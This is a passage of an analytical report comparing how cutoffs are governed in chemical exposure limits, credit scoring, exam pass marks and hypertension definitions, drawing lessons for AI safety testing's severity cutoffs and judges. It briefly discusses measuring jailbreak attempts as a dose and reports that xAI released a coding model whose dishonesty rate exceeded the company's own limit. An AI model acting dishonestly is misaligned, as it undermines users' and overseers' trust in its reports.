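Manufacturers use bisphenol A to make polycarbonate plastic, and small amounts get into food. In 2015, EFSA set a limit of 4,000 nanograms (billionths of a gram) per kilogram of body weight per day. EFSA made the limit temporary because too much about the chemical's effects was uncertain (*Bisphenol A in food is a health risk*). EFSA (2023) replaced it with a limit of 0.2 nanograms, 20,000 times lower. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, BfR, rejected the new figure and derived a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's new limit and a twentieth of the old one.

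The agencies started from different effects. EFSA used studies of mice whose mothers had received bisphenol A while pregnant and nursing. The young mice had a larger share of Th17 cells, a type of immune cell, in their spleens. BfR's *Bisphenol A in everyday products* bases its value on lower sperm counts in adult rats.

BfR does not accept that the change in immune cells was harmful. The mice were healthy and showed no inflammation. Researchers have linked Th17 cells to psoriasis and autoimmune disease, but BfR says it is unclear whether the extra cells help cause these illnesses or merely accompany them. It also cites a large American study that exposed rats to bisphenol A for two years, starting in the womb, and checked for more than 530 possible immune effects. The study found no harmful ones, even at a dose 125 million times EFSA's limit.

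The two agencies also converted animal doses into human doses differently. EFSA relied on a study of bisphenol A levels in the blood of mice. According to BfR, that study measured only one or two animals and stopped after an hour, while two better studies followed enough animals for 24 hours and got clearly different results. BfR thinks the choice of study alone made EFSA's limit 10 to 100 times too low. If so, the choice of effect and the agencies' different handling of uncertainty account for the remaining factor of 10 to 100.

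BfR also had other objections to the evidence. EFSA mostly considered studies from 2013 to 2018. The mice in the key study lived in polycarbonate cages, so they had probably absorbed additional bisphenol A, and nobody knows their true dose.

The objection about blood levels seems easier to resolve, since researchers could measure more mice for longer. More data on immune cells would also help, but might not end the argument. Someone who wants to prevent the earliest signs of trouble could count the change as adverse, while others would wait for evidence of illness. Testers who disagree about whether a borderline output is harmful are in much the same position.

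Other experts are divided. The European Medicines Agency made essentially the same criticisms as BfR. AgencyIQ's *EFSA’s novel BPA assessment approach defended amid national regulatory dissent* reports that dozens of European and American scientists and clinicians backed EFSA's limit in an April 2024 journal article and criticised BfR and the US Food and Drug Administration for opposing it.

The choice of limit determines whether ordinary people appear to be at risk. EFSA's 2015 estimates, which used data from 2008 to 2012, put adults' daily intake from food and thermal paper at about 200 to 1,100 nanograms per kilogram. That whole range is below the 2015 limit, at or above BfR's limit, and at least 1,000 times higher than EFSA's current one. Assessment and management are formally separate because EU lawmakers decide which measures to take, but an assessment that puts nearly everyone over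 the limit makes it hard for them to do nothing.

Publishing the reasons and consulting on them didn't produce agreement, although COT (2026) notes that EFSA's final limit was higher than the one it first proposed. But EFSA and BfR published a joint document on where they differ. A reader who trusts the longer blood studies but shares EFSA's worry about immune cells can work out roughly what the limit would be. Readers of an AI defect rate can't make a similar estimate if the company hasn't published its scale and scoring instructions.

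### Companies and the limits on their own products

Limits on chemicals in workplace air have a less open history. Many countries took theirs from the Threshold Limit Values of the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a voluntary organisation with no formal ties to the US government. After Congress passed a workplace safety law in 1970, almost all the limits on ACGIH's 1968 list became enforceable federal standards.

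Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, examined the evidence that ACGIH cited for its limits. Unpublished information from companies had been important for 89 substances and was the only basis for another 15. These 104 substances made up more than a sixth of the list. They could find written copies of far less than half of the unpublished information, and some of it had apparently reached the committee by telephone.

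Employees of chemical companies also drafted the case for limits on their employers' products. In the 1970s, a toxicologist from Dow was primarily responsible for vinyl chloride, chloroform and several Dow pesticides, and a DuPont employee for DuPont's products. ACGIH listed them as consultants and said they didn't officially vote. Hervey Elkins, a longtime committee member who worked for the state of Massachusetts, complained in 1975 that industry representatives often recommended limits much higher than the levels at which their own plants took action.

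Limits could change quickly, as they did for two lead additives for petrol. In January 1968 the committee announced that it was considering lowering both limits from 0.075 milligrams per cubic metre of air. On 1 April a DuPont employee told the chairman that workers exposed to more than this had roughly normal amounts of lead in their urine. The committee met over the next two days and raised the limits to 0.10 and 0.15. Castleman and Ziem found no written report from DuPont.

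In another case, the committee's documentation described a DuPont experiment on six rats as causing no deaths. DuPont's report also recorded that all six rats had shrunken testicles. It is unclear whether the company told the committee about this, but readers of the documentation would have had no reason to suspect the injury.

These findings don't show that every limit based on company data was too high. Castleman and Ziem acknowledge that they used judgement to decide when unpublished data had been important, and that other experts would have produced slightly different lists. The committee also had few alternatives to company data. Before 1971 the federal government didn't regulate hazards in most workplaces, so companies held most of the information about exposed workers. The committee's chairman, Herbert Stokinger, complained in 1969 that they released too little of it.

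Separate evidence indicates that some limits were too lenient. Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, reviewed the human studies ACGIH had cited and found 158 data sets that recorded both the exposure and how many people it had affected. Some of the cited studies reported health effects at or below the limit, although ACGIH described its limits as levels at which nearly all workers could be exposed repeatedly without harm.

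ACGIH replied that the full committee approves every limit and is collectively responsible for it. In 1993, Rappaport credited the organisation with adopting formal procedures against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem disagreed in *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists* (1994). They wrote that the policy was only an understanding that members would raise possible conflicts with the chair, and that members did not have to disclose their consulting income even to ACGIH. A typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances, so the unpaid volunteers had little chance to check one another's drafts.

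Castleman and Ziem also found that ACGIH had removed the references to unpublished company data without reviewing the limits based on that data. For 85% of the substances whose documentation ACGIH revised in 1991, nobody had examined the limit in the previous five years. If this is right, the revision made things worse, because readers could no longer tell which limits had come from companies.

ACGIH (2021) now states that it bases its limits on peer-reviewed literature and aims for a balanced process free of conflicts of interest. That standard is better than the old practice. Public declarations of income and open minutes, which Castleman and Ziem had asked for, would make it easier to check whether ACGIH meets it.

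The limits were hard to update once other bodies had adopted them. In 1989, the US workplace safety regulator tried to replace its ageing standards and took about 350 of the 376 new limits from ACGIH's 1987 list. Industry groups challenged the rule, and a court overturned it in 1992. Companies could also contest individual limits. In 1991, the Formaldehyde Institute, a trade group, invoked a clause in ACGIH's by-laws to fight a proposal to lower the limit for formaldehyde.

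AI developers are in a similar position to the chemical companies because they hold most of the data on how people use their models. An outside committee setting a severity cutoff would probably need their help. It could accept their data but bar employees from drafting the cutoff for their own employer's product, and it could refuse to rely on data it wasn't allowed to publish.

### A severity score is not a dose

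Toxicologists observe harm directly by giving animals known doses and counting how many develop tumours or lose weight. AI testers have only a judge's severity scores, and nobody tracks what happens to the people who read the model's outputs. Without a curve linking scores to actual harm, testers can't calculate a benchmark dose or an equivalent.

The number of jailbreak attempts is closer to a dose. Testers can vary it and watch the share of successful attacks rise. They could then report how many attempts it takes to reach a 10% chance of a harmful output, with a lower confidence bound. But the response would still be an output that a judge called harmful, so someone would have to choose a severity cutoff before drawing the dose-response curve.

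Uncertainty factors don't transfer to severity scores either, because dividing a dose gives a meaningful smaller dose, while severity scores only rank outputs. Dividing Microsoft's default cutoff of 3 by 10 gives 0.3, and since scores are whole numbers, every output scoring above 0 would count as a defect. Testers could instead divide the acceptance limit, allowing a defect rate of 0.3% rather than 3%, to account for the difference between test prompts and real use. Toxicologists can compare how mice and people process a chemical before they choose a factor. Without similar evidence on how defect rates in tests compare with those in real products, AI testers would be guessing at theirs.

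Time is also a problem. EPA took almost 12 years to finalize its draft guidance, while developers release new models every few months. An old study of bisphenol A can still be useful because the molecule is the same as it was in 2015, but a defect rate measured before a model's latest update may no longer describe the product people are using.

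## How does credit scoring govern its cutoffs?

Lenders mostly choose their own cutoff for accepting borrowers, but banks can't freely choose what counts as a default. An AI severity cutoff resembles the definition of default because it determines which outcomes count as bad. The organisation that runs the AI test usually sets the severity cutoff.

### How a lender picks a cutoff

A credit score ranks applicants by how likely they are to fall behind on payments. To use it, a lender needs a table that converts each score into a probability of default, based on how earlier borrowers with that score behaved. If a repaid loan earns the lender M and a default costs it L, then by the earlier rule for weighing two kinds of mistake, a loan with default probability p is worth making when

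p < M ÷ (M + L)

A hypothetical lender with 10,000 applicants earns $500 on each repaid loan and loses $4,500 on each default. It breaks even on a loan when the probability of default is 500 ÷ (500 + 4,500) = 10%.

| Credit score | Applicants | Probability of default | Expected profit per loan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 or more | 4,000 | 1% | $450 |
| 660–699 | 2,000 | 4% | $300 |
| 620–659 | 2,000 | 8% | $100 |
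| 580–619 | 1,000 | 15% | −$250 |
| Below 580 | 1,000 | 30% | −$1,000 |

The next table shows what happens at different cutoffs if the lender approves everybody at or above them.

| Cutoff | Approved | Defaults | Share of loans that default | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% | $1.80 million |
| 660 | 6,000 | 120 | 2.0% | $2.40 million |
| 620 | 8,000 | 280 | 3.5% | $2.60 million |
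| 580 | 9,000 | 430 | 4.8% | $2.35 million |

The lender earns most with a cutoff of 620. At 580, the overall default rate of 4.8% is still well below the break-even point, but the additional 1,000 loans lose money. A cutoff of 660 would more than halve the number of defaults but shut out 2,000 applicants, 1,840 of whom would have repaid. The calculation includes only the lender's lost profit on them.

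The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, describes the same trade-off in *Scoring and Modeling*, a chapter of its 2007 manual for examiners. Each bank sets a cutoff based on how much risk it is willing to take, and can use different cutoffs for different groups of customers. A bank that wants to grow can lower the cutoff and accept more losses.

Lenders need to check the probabilities regularly, because a score can keep ranking people correctly while the risk at every score rises. The FDIC gives the example of a score at which 1 in 20 borrowers are expected to default but 5 in 20 do. The invented lender would expect to earn an average of $250 per loan at that score but would lose $750. If every probability in the first table doubled in a recession, the best cutoff would move from 620 to 660.

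Lenders can make this correction because they eventually find out who repaid, although it may take up to two years. They don't see how rejected applicants would have behaved, so the builders of a scoring model have to guess. AI testers rarely get feedback comparable to repayment, but unlike lenders, they can examine the outputs that failed.

### Who decides what counts as default

The lender in the example had 280 defaults among 8,000 loans at its best cutoff. Whether that number is right depends on how late a borrower has to be. Suppose the bank's records look like this:

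| Payments late by more than | Loans | Share of all loans |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 640 | 8% |
| 60 days | 400 | 5% |
| 90 days | 280 | 3.5% |
| 180 days | 160 | 2% |

An exceedance curve for lateness shows the share of loans overdue by more than each number of days. A bank that could choose 180 days as its cutoff for default would lower its reported default rate to 2% without collecting any more money. It might also need less capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, because some banks calculate their required capital from their own default estimates.

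EU law defines default for capital purposes. A borrower is in default when a material payment is more than 90 days late, or when the bank considers full repayment unlikely unless it takes a step such as selling the collateral. According to Management Solutions, a consultancy, the details are in Article 178 of the Capital Requirements Regulation, guidelines from the European Banking Authority (EBA), and a separate regulation on which amounts are material.

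For consumer loans, the 90-day count normally starts only when the overdue amount exceeds both €100 and 1% of what the borrower owes the bank. Somebody who owes €20,000 therefore has to be more than €200 behind before the count starts.

"Unlikely to repay" leaves more room for judgement, and the EBA has narrowed it with a number. If a bank eases the terms for a borrower in difficulty and the expected payments lose more than 1% of their present value, the bank must record a default. Suppose a borrower owes a single payment of €10,000 and the bank postpones it without charging extra interest. At an interest rate of 6%, a delay of t years reduces the payment's present value by

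1 − 1.06⁻ᵗ

This is 0.97% for two months and 1.45% for three, so adding the third month makes the concession count as a default. A bank might refuse the third month for that reason alone, even if the extra month would help the borrower recover.

EU lawmakers told the EBA to review the guidelines and the flexibility they gave banks. The EBA published a proposal in July 2025 and its final report in May 2026. According to RegAlert (2026), a regulatory news service, the EBA rejected requests to raise the 1% threshold because a higher one would make the definition less uniform and hinder efforts to reduce bad loans. It did loosen a rule for factoring, in which a bank buys a company's unpaid invoices, from 30 days late to 90. Banks could argue for a more lenient definition but couldn't adopt one on their own.

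Lenders have more freedom when they build a scoring model. The FDIC notes that banks define a "bad" account differently for this purpose and need not use the definition they apply when writing off loans. A lender that wants early warning of trouble might count any borrower 60 days late as bad. Likewise, an AI developer could use whatever severity cutoff it found useful during training and still report its results at a common cutoff.

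The three AI settings described at the start have rough counterparts in lending.

| AI testing | Lending | Who chooses it in lending |
|---|---|---|
| Severity cutoff | Definition of default | Lawmakers and regulators, for bank capital |
| Acceptance limit | Highest default rate the lender will tolerate | The lender |
| Filter threshold | Lowest credit score the lender will accept | The lender |

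The 90-day cutoff is arbitrary, since a borrower who is 89 days late is hardly safer than one who is 91 days late. The rule is useful because it makes banks' figures comparable and prevents any bank from improving its own by waiting longer to record a default. A fixed severity cutoff would have the same benefits only if testers also used the same scale and judge, because it is harder for two judges to agree on severity than for two banks to agree on a count of days.

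### Who checks the lender's model

From 2011, US banks followed guidance known as SR 11-7 on managing the risk that a model is wrong or misused. Regulators replaced it on 17 April 2026 with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version keeps the idea of "effective challenge", in which a model is critically examined by experts who are independent enough to be objective and have enough influence in the bank to get it changed.

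Banks normally validate a model before using it and then compare its predictions with what borrowers do. Under the FDIC manual, examiners check a bank's validation work but don't validate the models themselves. The manual also warns against trusting a purchased model just because the rest of the industry uses it. A deployer that adopts Microsoft's judge and default cutoff without testing either on its own product takes the same risk.

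The 2026 guidance is not enforceable, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. They expect the guidance to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, so it wouldn't cover a language model that a bank used to score its chatbot's answers for harm. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI.

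### Counting the exceptions

A cutoff means little if staff can ignore it whenever they like. Lenders call such exceptions overrides. In *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), the OCC recommended two measures:

high-side override rate = (applicants rejected despite scoring above the cutoff) ÷ (all applicants above the cutoff)

low-side override rate = (applicants approved despite scoring below the cutoff) ÷ (all applicants below the cutoff)

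If the invented lender kept its cutoff at 620 but approved 200 of the 2,000 applicants below it, the low-side rate would be 10%. Those approvals are only 2% of all applications, so a bank that divided by all applications would make its exceptions look much rarer. If the 200 borrowers came from the 580–619 band and defaulted at that band's usual rate, they would cost the lender $50,000.

Some overrides are sensible, for example when an applicant has large deposits at the bank that the model doesn't take into account. The OCC distinguished overrides based on such information from those based on bank policy or a "gut feeling". It wanted banks to record the reason for each override and track how the loans turned out. It also recommended keeping a log of events that might affect results, such as a change in lending strategy, but many banks didn't keep one.

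Some banks reported fewer overrides by replacing the single cutoff with a band, for example from 190 to 210 on their own scale. An analyst decided on every applicant inside the band, and the bank left these applicants out of its override count. The OCC called this inappropriate and recommended measuring overrides against the upper end of the band. An applicant who scored 200 and got a loan then counts as an override, so the bank can see how well its analysts judge borderline cases.

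The OCC withdrew this bulletin in April 2026 along with its other older guidance on models. The formulas would still be useful to AI companies. When xAI released a coding model with a dishonesty rate above the company's own limit, it made what a bank would call a low-side override. A record of such exceptions would include the reason for each and any harm that followed. It should also include models a company held back even though they met its limits.

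### What a rejected applicant can challenge

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender can't just say that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score. It has to name the main factors, such as recent late payments. These factors explain the applicant's score and help applicants correct mistakes in their records, but they don't explain why the lender chose that cutoff.

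Discrimination law used to let people challenge the cutoff itself. Suppose the invented lender's applicants came from two ethnic groups of equal size. Raising the cutoff from 620 to 660 might unintentionally reduce approvals from 90% to 75% in one group and from 70% to 45% in the other. According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), an advocacy group, Regulation B had included an "effects test" since 1977. Under that test, a practice with such an effect could be illegal if the lender couldn't justify it. This lender would have had trouble justifying the higher cutoff, because it also lowered profit.

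The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) removed the test in April 2026 through a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*. The bureau holds that the act prohibits only intentional discrimination. A lender still can't set a higher cutoff for one ethnic group, or make exceptions for white applicants that it refuses to similar Black applicants. The rule doesn't change the Fair Housing Act, a separate law that covers mortgages. The rule's summary lists changes on three subjects, which don't include the reasons lenders give to rejected applicants.

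The new rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and still applies to lenders while its opponents challenge it in court. The groups behind the first lawsuit did not ask the judge to suspend the rule, and the two sides will be filing arguments until 12 January 2027 (Consumer Finance Monitor, 2026). *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second lawsuit, which the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed on 29 October.

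### When producing the score is the decision

In Germany, the company SCHUFA calculates credit scores, and banks decide whether to lend. After a bank refused a woman a loan, she asked SCHUFA how it had calculated her score. SCHUFA explained its method in general terms but withheld the weights as a trade secret. She complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse, and after it took no action against SCHUFA, she went to court.

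EU data protection law gives people a right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it made no decisions and only supplied a score. But a German court found that banks refused consumer loans to people with low scores in almost all cases.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the bank that made the formal decision didn't know how the score had come about, and SCHUFA, the scoring agency that did know, could deny having decided anything. Boardman and Lölfing explain in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the ruling therefore puts the duty on the scoring agency.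 According to Michalsons, a law firm, the court sent the case back to Germany to settle whether a national exemption allowed the scoring.

The ruling protects people who are subject to a decision, so it doesn't apply to a judge that scores a chatbot's text. But its reasoning fits AI testing quite well. If deployers nearly always accept a vendor's "pass" and "fail" labels, the vendor in effect decides which outputs are harmful, even if its contract leaves that decision to the deployer. Deployers who read the flagged outputs and choose their own cutoff would have a better claim to be making the decision themselves.

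### What happened at a score of 620

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders, helped make a FICO score of 620 an important cutoff in American mortgage lending. FICO is the most widely used credit score in the US. In the 1990s, the two companies published research that linked about half of all defaults to borrowers with scores below 620, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. Lenders came to treat a borrower with 621 much better than one with 619, and the number of mortgages jumped at 620.

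*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) found that subprime mortgages, which went to riskier borrowers, defaulted around 10% to 25% more often when the borrower's credit score was just above 620 than when it was just below. One would expect the borrowers just above 620 to default about as often as those just below, or slightly less.

A cutoff can produce this result by changing how closely the lender screens applicants, even when those on both sides are equally risky. In a hypothetical example, 100 applicants fall on each side of 620, and 10 in each group would default. Below 620, the lender checks everyone carefully and catches 5 of the 10, so 5 of its 95 loans go bad, or 5.3%. Above 620, it skips those checks, and 10 of its 100 loans go bad.

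Keys and colleagues argued that lenders screened borrowers above 620 less closely because they could easily sell those loans to investors, who would then bear the losses. The effect appeared only where a lender's own enquiries could have revealed something the score missed.

Bubb and Kaufman disputed this in *Securitization and moral hazard* (2014). They argued that lenders screened more carefully below 620 because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac told them to in their guidelines, and would have done so whether or not loans above that score were easier to sell. If so, the jump in defaults is not evidence that selling loans made lenders careless.

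Keys and colleagues replied that an earlier version of this analysis had wrongly mixed loans sold to private investors with loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. They also argued that the private market had used 620 only for loans with little documentation. Bubb and Kaufman (2011) answered those objections and kept their view. Bubb and Kaufman's explanation seems at least as plausible, since lenders had a published reason to change their checks at exactly 620. The jump in defaults alone can't show which explanation is right, because both predict it.

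Either way, similar borrowers got different treatment because of a point or two. Something similar could happen in AI testing if a company has people review every output that the judge scores 4 or more but none that it scores 3. The reviewers would correct the judge's mistakes above the cutoff, but harmful outputs that the judge had scored too low would still count as passes.

Fannie Mae has since dropped its minimum credit score of 620 for loans assessed by Desktop Underwriter, its automated system. Under the *Selling Guide Announcement (SEL-2025-09)* (2025), the change applies to new applications from 16 November 2025. National Mortgage News' *Fannie Mae updates credit score language in DU update* (2025) reports that lenders must still request credit scores. According to National Mortgage Professional's *Fannie Mae Ending Its Hard 620 Score Cutoff* (2025), the software now relies on its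 own analysis of the borrower's risk, and Freddie Mac had already made a similar change.

Bill Pulte, the federal housing regulator, called Fannie Mae's removal of its minimum credit score for DU loans a "small or nothing deal for underwriting" (MPA, *Fannie Mae scraps minimum credit score for DU loans*, 2025). Fannie Mae's underwriting software can now weigh a low score against a borrower's other circumstances, which is fairer to someone with a score of 619 and healthy savings. But it still rejects some loans, and borrowers can no longer look up a minimum score to see whether theirs will be rejected.

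## How do exams and medicine control changes to a cutoff?

Exam boards and medical panels follow written procedures when they change a cutoff. They usually ask a panel of experts for a recommendation and its reasons. These procedures make changes easier to trace, but they haven't stopped US states from lowering a pass mark and announcing better results, or medical panels from widening the definition of a disease without properly studying the harms.

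Exam and health statistics work like a defect rate. A state reports the share of pupils who score at or above its cutoff for "proficient", and health statisticians report the share of adults whose blood pressure is at or above the cutoff for hypertension. Moving the cutoff can change either share a lot without anyone learning more or becoming ill.

### How a panel sets a pass mark

Many exam boards use the Angoff method. According to *An inexpensive retrospective standard setting method based on item facilities*, the exams that use it include Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam and British tests for doctors from abroad. Each panellist imagines a candidate who is barely good enough to pass, and estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. Panellists who find this difficult can picture 100 such candidates and estimate how many would get the question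 right, as *Determining intra-standard-setter inconsistency in the Angoff method* explains. The organisers add up each panellist's estimates and average the totals:

pass mark = (sum of all panellists' estimates for all questions) ÷ (number of panellists)

Here is an invented exam with five questions and three panellists.

| Question | Panellist A | Panellist B | Panellist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
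| 2 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total | 3.10 | 2.60 | 2.70 |

The average total is 2.8, so a candidate needs three correct answers to pass. If A had decided alone, the pass mark would have been 3.1 and a candidate would have needed four. On a 100-question exam with similar estimates, A would set the pass mark at 62 and B at 52.

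Panellists disagree partly because each has a different idea of a barely competent candidate. In a common variant of the Angoff method, they see one another's estimates and then revise their own. *Insights into the Angoff method* cites research in which discussion brought panellists' estimates closer together but no closer to how candidates performed. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that its estimates are accurate.

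The method can also produce a pass mark very different from the customary one. In Yim and Shin (2020), *Using the Angoff method to set a standard on mock exams*, 16 nursing professors applied it to two mock versions of Korea's nursing licensing exam. They arrived at pass marks of 74.4 and 76.8, compared with the traditional 60% of the total score.

A panel could set an acceptance limit for a chatbot in much the same way. Its members would imagine a barely acceptable chatbot and estimate how many of its 100 replies to each prompt would be harmful. They would first have to agree on which replies count as harmful, so they would still need a severity cutoff.

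### What US testing standards require

Three American professional bodies publish the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. A training text from one of them, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME), quotes several rules from the 1999 edition (*Module 22 Standard setting II Contemporary Methods*, 2025). Under these rules, test organisers should clearly document how they set a cutoff and why. If the panellists exchanged information, the organisers should also explain how the panellists may have influenced one another.

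Under two other rules, organisers should report the typical size of the error in scores near each cutoff and estimate what percentage of candidates would get the same result if they took the test twice. AI testers could produce a similar figure by having the judge score every output twice and counting how many stay on the same side of the severity cutoff.

The standards leave the choice of cutoff to the organisers. *Oklahoma 2024 Standard Setting Evaluation Report*, by Davis-Becker, Buckendahl and colleagues, uses the 2014 edition to review Oklahoma's cutoffs and assumes from the start that there are no "correct" or "true" cut scores for a panel to find.

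### What happened when Wisconsin lowered its cutoffs

Wisconsin lowered its cutoffs for the 2024 school tests and renamed the levels, so that "below basic" became "developing". Route Fifty's *Responding to post-pandemic norms, more states are lowering test standards* (2024) quotes David Johns, an associate superintendent, as saying that comparing the results with those of 2023 was "like apples to apple juice". Oklahoma and Alaska made similar changes around the same time, and New York had lowered its cutoffs the year before.

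The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test that pupils take in every state. States can't change its cutoffs, so it provides a check on their own results. The Kansas Policy Institute, an advocacy group that criticises lower standards, gives these proficiency rates for reading among Wisconsin's eighth-graders, who are about 13 or 14 years old:

| Year | Proficient on the state test | Proficient on NAEP |
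|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 37% | 35% |
| 2022 | 32% | 32% |
| 2024 | 48% | 32% |

The state's rate rose by 16 percentage points between 2022 and 2024, while the NAEP rate stayed the same. The lower cutoff is by far the most likely explanation for most of the rise, though extra teaching for pupils near the pass mark might account for a small part of it.

NAEP can also show roughly where a state's cutoff lies. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES), part of the US Department of Education, takes the share of pupils who pass the state test and finds the NAEP score that the same share reached. In 2022, 32% of Wisconsin's eighth-graders passed the state reading test and 32% were proficient on NAEP, so the two cutoffs were about equally demanding. In 2024, 48% passed the state test, so the equivalent NAEP score was one that 48% of pupils reached, which is lower than the score that 32% reached.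 NCES's *2024 preliminary findings* place Wisconsin's new cutoff in NAEP's Basic range, one level below Proficient.

NCES warns that these results don't show that NAEP's levels are more valid than a state's. The tests have different purposes and can differ in content, so NAEP is more useful for detecting that a cutoff has moved than for deciding where it should be.

Wisconsin's new cutoff was also fairly ordinary. For eighth-grade reading, 39 of the 51 cutoffs that NCES mapped were in the Basic range. *Testing Our Patience*, a report by the Institute for Reforming Government, another advocacy group, cites public records indicating that the state superintendent wanted standards that matched other states', which is a legitimate reason. The same records indicate that staff gave decision-makers information based on a proficiency rate of either 50% or 55%. People setting a cutoff should know its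 likely effect, but they can use that knowledge to pick the result they want.

### How Oklahoma bypassed the responsible commission

In 2017, Oklahoma set its cutoffs to match national standards such as NAEP's. It lowered them in 2024 and didn't mention the change when it published improved scores, according to FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States*. State records later showed that under the old cutoffs the 2024 results would have been the same as in 2023 or slightly worse.

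Oklahoma law makes a commission responsible for determining the cutoffs and for setting up panels to review the written descriptions of each performance level. But Davis-Becker and colleagues found that the commission became involved only when the panels' final results came up for approval. The state's technical advisers had told the education department that it might not need new cutoffs because the curriculum had changed so little.

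The panels seem to have worked reasonably well. Teachers and other experts received training, revised their judgements over several rounds and mostly felt confident in the cutoffs they recommended. The contractor's report compared proficiency rates under the old and new cutoffs, but the commissioners who made the decision received the results without that comparison. They also didn't know how far the new cutoffs would differ from NAEP's, according to News From The States.

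The official reviewers asked for the original plan and the individual panellists' judgements but received neither. Technical advisers and the contractor's staff said nondisclosure agreements prevented them from talking. So even the reviewers couldn't establish why the department had started the process or what it hoped to achieve.

In 2024, Oklahoma's English proficiency rate averaged 22 percentage points higher on its own tests than on NAEP, compared with a gap of about 15 points in the region. Its proficiency rates were still within the range of neighbouring states, so the lower cutoffs were defensible, but the public needed to know about them to understand the scores. Palmer reported for Oklahoma Watch that when the state raised the cutoffs again in 2025, scores looked significantly lower although pupils hadn't learned less.

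### Hypertension at 130/80

In November 2017, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the US cutoff for hypertension from 140/90 to 130/80. The first number is the pressure when the heart beats, the second is the pressure between beats, and reaching either is enough for the diagnosis. Muntner and colleagues estimated that the change raised the share of US adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%, but raised the share who should take drugs for it only from 34.3% to 36.2%. *Potential impacts of the 2017 … high blood pressure guideline on Chinese adults* cites both estimates.

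Out of every 1,000 adults, 137 more had hypertension under the new definition, but only 19 more qualified for drugs. The old guideline already recommended drugs for some people below 140/90, such as those with diabetes. The panel separated the cutoff for diagnosis from the rule for treatment, much as an AI company can set its severity cutoff and filter threshold at different scores.

The most important evidence came from SPRINT, a trial of 9,361 Americans aged 50 or over. Doctors tried to bring systolic blood pressure (the first number in a reading) below 120 in one group and below 140 in the other. The organisers stopped the trial early, after about three years, because the lower target was clearly better. The lower target reduced the combined rate of heart attacks, strokes, heart failure and cardiovascular deaths by 25%, and deaths from all causes by 27%, according to *Review of Blood Pressure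 Control in Vulnerable Older Adults*.

Those are large benefits, but the participants were unusually likely to develop heart disease. *Lipids, blood pressure and kidney update 2015* notes that 61% had at least a 15% risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis* reports that treatment brought no benefit in trials of people with similar blood pressure but lower risk. SPRINT compared two treatment targets, so it didn't test whether diagnosing people at 130 makes them healthier.

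The American Academy of Family Physicians refused to endorse the guideline. It objected that the panel had made more than 100 recommendations but systematically reviewed the evidence on only four questions. It also objected that this review had not assessed the harms of a lower target (AAFP). According to the Ohio Academy of Family Physicians, the national academy was also concerned about how the panel had managed conflicts of interest. *Incremental benefits and harms of the 2017 … high blood pressure guideline* (Bell, Doust and Glasziou, 2018) reports that the American College of Physicians called the changes "not supported by evidence".

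In SPRINT, serious adverse events affected 38.3% of the group with the lower target and 37.1% of the other group, according to *ACC/AHA Hypertension Guideline*, an editorial on the change. The overall difference was small, but fainting, low blood pressure and acute kidney injury were significantly more common with the lower target.

The case for treating high-risk patients more intensively seems stronger than the case for diagnosing everyone at 130/80, since most of the newly diagnosed weren't supposed to get drugs anyway. But a diagnosis can have more consequences later, as when the 2025 version of the guideline expanded treatment for lower-risk adults (Sayed, Peterson and Navar, 2026, *Implications of the 2025 AHA/ACC high blood pressure guidelines*).

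### Who sits on the panels that define diseases

Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues (2013), in *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry*, examined 16 publications in which expert panels had changed the definitions of 14 common conditions. Ten widened a definition, one narrowed it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None rigorously assessed the possible harm of a wider definition.

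Fourteen of the 15 panels had published statements about their members' interests. On average, 75% of members had financial ties to drug or device companies, and the typical member with ties was linked to seven companies. One of these panels created the category "pre-hypertension" in 2003 for people just below the old cutoff. Three companies that sold blood pressure drugs each had ties to eight of its 11 members.

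Moynihan and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't show that the industry ties caused the changes, because it had no comparison group. In one of their cases, a panel narrowed the definition of anaemia in kidney disease even though 15 of its 17 members had industry ties, including 13 with ties to Amgen, which sold a drug for the condition.

Disclosure also didn't eliminate the ties. In 2009 and 2011, the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, recommended that guideline panels generally exclude people with such conflicts. The average share of members with ties was 76% on the 2012 panels, compared with 74% on earlier ones. This is only a rough test of the recommendation, because the 2012 panels may have started work too early for it to affect who sat on them.

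### A checklist for changing a definition

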